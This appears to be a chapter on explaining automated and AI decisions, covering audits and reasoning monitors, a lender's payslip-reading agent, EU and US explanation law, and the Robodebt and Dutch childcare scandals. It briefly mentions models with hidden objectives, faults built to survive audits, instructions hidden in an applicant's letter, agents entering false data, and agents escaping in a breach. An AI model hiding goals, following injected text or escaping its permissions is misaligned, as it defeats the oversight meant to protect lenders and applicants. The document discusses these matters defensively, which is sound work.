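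One reading of these results is that imperfect evidence can still reveal real faults. Three teams found a hidden objective, and monitors sometimes catch misconduct by reading a model's reasoning. No security measure catches every fault, and a team that ignored this evidence would miss some it could have found. Korbak and colleagues take this position and recommend monitoring in addition to other safety measures.

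On the other reading, such evidence mostly makes people feel safer. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model helps it pass an audit even though the account fails under scrutiny. Korbak and colleagues themselves caution against a false sense of safety, because harmless-looking reasoning doesn't show that a model is harmless.

A clean audit makes a serious hidden fault in a model less likely, but how much less depends on how often audits catch such faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that audits never raise false alarms. If audits catch 75% of these faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.7%. If they catch only 25%, it lowers the chance to 7.7%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for language models, and it would be lower for a fault that someone had designed to survive an audit. But a fault that auditors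 have found and confirmed by experiment is real regardless of the detection rate.

A sensible policy is to let a confirmed fault stop a release, but not to give an agent more power just because an audit or monitor found nothing.

### Letting a readable rule decide

An organisation can also design the system so that less depends on understanding the language model. The lender could use the model only to read payslips and letters and fill in three fields. Ordinary software would then apply the lender's readable formula to those fields to calculate the risk and make the decision. An auditor could recalculate every decision from the fields without knowing how the model works.

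The formula also shows which extraction errors matter. Our applicant has log-odds of 0.8, and each year in the job lowers them by 0.1. To turn the refusal into an approval, the model would have to overstate the applicant's time in the job by at least eight years or overlook both late payments. The lender should therefore get the record of late payments from the credit bureau rather than from the applicant's letter. An instruction hidden in the letter could then change only the years in the job, and the lender could check any long period of employment by hand.

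This design moves the uncertainty to the extraction step. If the model gets each of three fields right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all three are right in about 94% of cases. The lender can measure the model's accuracy by comparing a sample of extracted fields with the documents, which is much easier than judging whether a chain of thought is faithful.

Limited evidence supports such designs. Orgad and colleagues describe a system by Prenosil and colleagues that combined GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system to extract clinical data. According to Orgad and colleagues, the system's transparency let radiologists use it with confidence while keeping oversight. Confidence is a weak measure of success, and a stronger test would compare the errors radiologists miss when using this system with those they miss when using GPT-4 alone.

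Young describes a related method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program accurately shows how the software reached the answer, because the software followed it exactly. The model can still mistranslate the question, and Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended problems that can't be written as a program. The lender's design has the same limit, so it suits a decision based on a few facts but not a chatbot that gives general advice.

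### Narrow permissions and checkable citations

Some tasks can't be reduced to a readable rule, but the organisation can still limit what the model can do. The payslip agent only needs to read one application and fill in three fields, so the organisation can deny it internet access, other customers' files and the power to approve a loan. If software outside the model enforces these limits, they hold whether or not anyone understands the model's reasoning.

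The case for narrow permissions comes mainly from ordinary computer security, where limiting what a program can reach limits the damage when it fails. A security team can test these permissions without understanding the model, by trying each forbidden action from the agent's account and checking whether the system blocks it. The agents' escape in the July breach shows why the team has to repeat these tests. Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, for example by entering a false income in a field it is supposed to fill in.

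Checkable citations help with that problem. The lender could require the model to attach an exact quotation and page number to each fact it extracts. Software can confirm that the words appear on that page, and a reviewer can compare them with the extracted value in a few seconds. The quotation gives the reviewer independent evidence about whether the income is right, although, unlike a chain of thought, it doesn't describe how the model found it.

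The evidence that citations help people catch an AI's mistakes is indirect. In the LSAT experiment, written reasoning helped people correct the AI's mistakes, perhaps because each question contained everything they needed to check the argument. Readers can check a quotation in a similar way when the source document is next to it. But a citation can be genuine and still not support the claim, as in some of the automatically written model cards. Software that only looks for matching words can't detect this, so someone has to read the quotation.

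Even an accurate citation can't show that the document is genuine. If the applicant forged the payslip, the model can quote the false income correctly and the reviewer will find it on the right page. To catch the forgery, the lender has to ask the employer or the payroll service.

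## Explanations owed to affected people and to supervisors

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary for a lender. Its readable formula and careful records help a refused applicant only if someone outside the lender can demand an explanation and get a wrong decision reversed.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

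Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should give her its formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

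The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also understand how the company used the data. The company has this duty even if its system is complicated.

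Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The right to an explanation exists so that people can give their side and contest the decision, and few could do that if they were sent 800 decision trees. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

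The words "actually applied" may matter most in practice. A clear but unfaithful post hoc explanation seems to fail this requirement, because it describes a procedure the company didn't use. The CJEU also said that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the firm had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when this would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. An official can therefore check whether an explanation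 is true without making the formula public, provided the authority has someone who can understand the model.

CK's case also shows how long it can take to get an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and its decision was final. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, rejected her application even though Dun & Bradstreet had given her no new information. She had to sue again, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after her first victory. The Vienna court then still had to apply that ruling.

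The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU decided in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a third party's score can count as such a decision if a company "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by buying its scores from someone else. It might still argue that the loan officer who confirmed our applicant's refusal after 40 seconds made the decision.

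### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

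An explanation of the AI system's role in our applicant's case would have to mention the payslip agent as well as the loan formula. If the lender bought that agent from a supplier, it needs a contract that entitles it to the necessary information. Customers whose payments a fraud detector blocks probably can't use Article 86, because of the Act's exemption for fraud detection, but they may still have a claim under the GDPR.

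The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in 2026 through an amending law called the Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so an applicant would probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

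### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals for decades, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach the required score.

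The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how this duty applies to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered complex algorithms, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered the proper use of the bureau's sample refusal forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with more than 60 other documents. The CFPB said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

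The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list this duty among the core changes. Under one of those changes, a neutral rule that harms one group more than another no longer counts as discriminatory under Regulation B unless the lender designed or used it as a deliberate proxy. Comparing outcomes by group can still reveal a problem, but it now carries less legal weight.

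*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, under which lenders that use machine learning remain responsible for giving accurate reasons. The number and date may be a mistake, because the description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. Lenders are safer relying on the regulation itself.

The official commentary on Regulation B gives lenders considerable freedom in choosing reasons. A lender may compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people it only just approved, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant did worst. With invented averages, the loan formula gives these results, where a higher number means more risk:

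| Input | Our applicant | Just approved: average | Difference | All applicants: average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| High debt | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Years in job | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.7 |

If the lender names two reasons, the first method gives missed payments and high debt, while the second gives missed payments and years in the job. An applicant who receives the second pair of reasons won't learn that reducing their debt below 40% of income would have been enough for approval. The lender could easily name all three inputs here, but a lender with 100 inputs has to leave most out. Under the commentary, a lender may also write just "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

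### A notice for the loan applicant

If our lender is in the EU, its notice might read like this:

> On 14 October 2026 we refused your application for a personal loan of €8,000. We used three facts about you. Your credit bureau file showed two missed payments and debts equal to 44% of your income. You said on your application form that you had been in your job for three years. Missed payments and debts above 40% of income raise our estimate of the risk that you will not repay, and time in your job lowers it. Your estimated risk was above our limit. We would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments, or if your debts had been below 40% of your income. Our software calculated the risk and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else, you can reply within 60 days. A different officer, who can reverse the decision, will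 answer within 14 days. You can also ask us for a copy of your data, and you can complain to the data protection authority.

This would probably satisfy the CJEU, since it identifies the data, explains how the lender used them and describes changes that would have led to approval. It doesn't give each input's contribution to the score, so a single letter doesn't reveal the formula. Whether the applicant can successfully contest the refusal depends on what went wrong:

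| Problem | Can the applicant discover it from the notice? | What they need next |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payments were somebody else's | Yes | A correction from the credit bureau and a new decision |
| They missed the payments while in hospital | Yes, because they know something the model doesn't | An officer who is allowed to take this into account |
| The score treats reliable young borrowers too harshly | No | An auditor or regulator with data on many applicants |
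| The notice doesn't match the real calculation | Probably not | An authority or court that can inspect the model and records |

The notice works best for the first problem. The credit bureau in our example discovered its mistake only in November, but the applicant could have spotted it as soon as the letter arrived. If the letter had listed only "credit history", the applicant might have assumed that the lender was right.

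The promise of an officer who can reverse the decision is just as important. If that officer only reruns the formula on the same figures, the answer will be the same even for an applicant who was in hospital. The lender could test the wording of its notices by giving volunteers examples about invented applicants, some containing errors, and counting how many volunteers spot the error and know what to do about it. It should also report how many real appeals succeed, and why.

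### What US bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors can look for problems that no single applicant could see. From 2011, US supervisors relied on guidance about the risks of using models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, test, monitor and control their models, including those they buy. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

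The agencies say the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complained that this left bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

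The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such a basis. It probably covers the lender's formula if the lender estimated the weights statistically from past loans, but it might not cover a harmful rule that somebody typed into a spreadsheet.

The OCC addressed generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026, in a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as US agencies now do under an executive order. Its 16 components cover subjects such as permitted uses, human oversight and testing. According to the National Law Review, the OCC wants examiners to fit AI risks into the categories that banks already manage instead of creating a new one.

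How strictly a bank should control a system depends on what could happen if it fails or someone misuses it, not on how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the OCC's illustrative method for scoring AI systems. One factor is explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as giving reasons for a credit refusal. Other factors are the decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how sensitive the data are. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, where the lender's payslip agent would probably belong.

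Linking explanations to the law on credit refusals makes the requirement more concrete than it is in most security guidance. But the law requires accurate reasons, and a language model's rationale may not reflect how it reached its decision. An examiner therefore needs to check that the rationale is accurate as well as on file. This is much easier if the agent only extracts facts and a readable formula makes the decision.

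The OCC also expects human reviewers to have the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that reviewers who must approve many cases may provide little real oversight. The law firm advises banks to keep enough evidence, including inputs, sources and tool calls, to reconstruct important outputs and actions. A bank generally remains responsible when it uses an outside supplier, even if the supplier built its product on another company's model.

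This framework creates no new requirements either. But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says examiners may refer to it when they assess banks under existing standards, so ignoring it would be risky for a bank.

Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, will cover AI and machine learning together with older kinds of model in a single document, Guideline E-23. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and does not exclude generative AI. In the US, the April guidance covers the loan formula and the November framework covers the payslip agent, although both contribute to the same decision. A supervisor who looks at the formula and the agent separately could miss errors that arise when one feeds the other.

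### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of relying too heavily on readable models. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if the person didn't provide fortnightly details, divided it by 26. If this average was higher than the income they had reported while on benefits, the government claimed a debt.

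Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Robodebt averages her income to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each fortnight on benefits and owes A$2,275, when she owes nothing.

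The calculation and its flaw were both easy to understand. A yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the law based benefits on income in each fortnight, so averaging the yearly total wasn't enough to establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

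The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that officials had received warnings from the start. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging might not comply with the law. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled his office about the legal position. Outside lawyers concluded in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left their advice in draft.

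Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. But these early-stage rulings applied only to the individual cases, and the tribunal didn't publish them. The government didn't appeal to the next level, where a published decision might have drawn attention, and it kept claiming debts from others in the same way. It stopped averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

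A clearer explanation would still have helped, since the early letters didn't make the role of averaging plain. But the formula was easy to read, and the officials running the scheme continued it even though they already knew how it worked.

Today's AI rules might not cover such a scheme. The US model guidance excludes simple arithmetic, and the EU AI Act isn't meant for software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR could still apply, because its right to an explanation covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

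### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checks. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

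The model selected people for checks, but much of the harm came afterwards. If parents couldn't show that they had paid their entire share of the childcare costs, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who could prove paying only €2,800 of a €3,000 contribution might have to repay the full €12,000 benefit. Some families that the model hadn't selected also came under investigation through their childcare agency.

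In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the injustice, which violated basic principles of the rule of law. Parents often couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some received incomplete files. They could go to court, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In 2017, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

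| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | Using nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful, but courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years |
| Disclosure | Officials kept the legal problem from the public and misled the Ombudsman | Parents didn't know why officials suspected them and couldn't always see their full files |
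| Appeal | People won individual cases, but the scheme carried on | Courts upheld full repayment until 2019 |
| Authority to stop | Lawyers gave warnings but couldn't end the scheme | An internal lawyer called for compensation but couldn't order it |

A faithful explanation of the model would have helped more in the Dutch case than in the Australian one. If staff or parents had seen that foreign nationality raised the score, they could have challenged this as discrimination. The explanation would not have helped a parent who was missing receipts for €200, because the demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law.

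It is also unclear whether today's rights would cover the Dutch model. It recommended people for checks, and an official decided afterwards whether they owed money. The government could argue that no decision was solely automated, and that being selected for a check doesn't significantly affect anyone. The parents' experience suggests that selection can have significant effects, but they would have had to win that argument before they could demand an explanation.

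### Whether a legal explanation helps anyone

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue against relying on a right to an explanation. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", because most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, so a company could meet its legal duty with a technical account that changes nothing for the person who receives it. They put more faith in measures that don't depend on individual complaints, such as assessing systems before use and certifying them.

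Later events support much of this. CK needed more than five years and several courts to establish what explanation a company owed her over a €10 contract. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested generally can't prove that a decision was wrong, and a company can choose a true explanation that hides an embarrassing one. US lenders can likewise choose between methods that produce different reasons for the same decision.

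Defenders of the right can reply that the CJEU rejected purely technical explanations for this reason, and tied the right to a person's ability to contest the decision. Not everyone has to use the right, because one person with a good lawyer can challenge a rule that affects hundreds of thousands of others, as happened in the Robodebt test case. Affected people are also often the only ones who know that a fact about them is wrong. An auditor who compares thousands of applications cannot tell that one applicant's missed payments belong to somebody else.

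The reply is convincing for data errors and for rules that apply equally to everyone. It is much weaker for statistical unfairness, which a person can't see from a single decision, so supervisors need access to the model and to decisions about many people. A successful challenge also has to help other people in the same position. In Robodebt, people kept receiving demands for debts calculated by a method that tribunal members had already rejected. The Royal Commission recommended that governments explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear way to have them reviewed, and open the underlying rules to independent experts. It also recommended that the tribunal publish early-stage decisions that reached significant legal conclusions, so that others who received demands could cite them.
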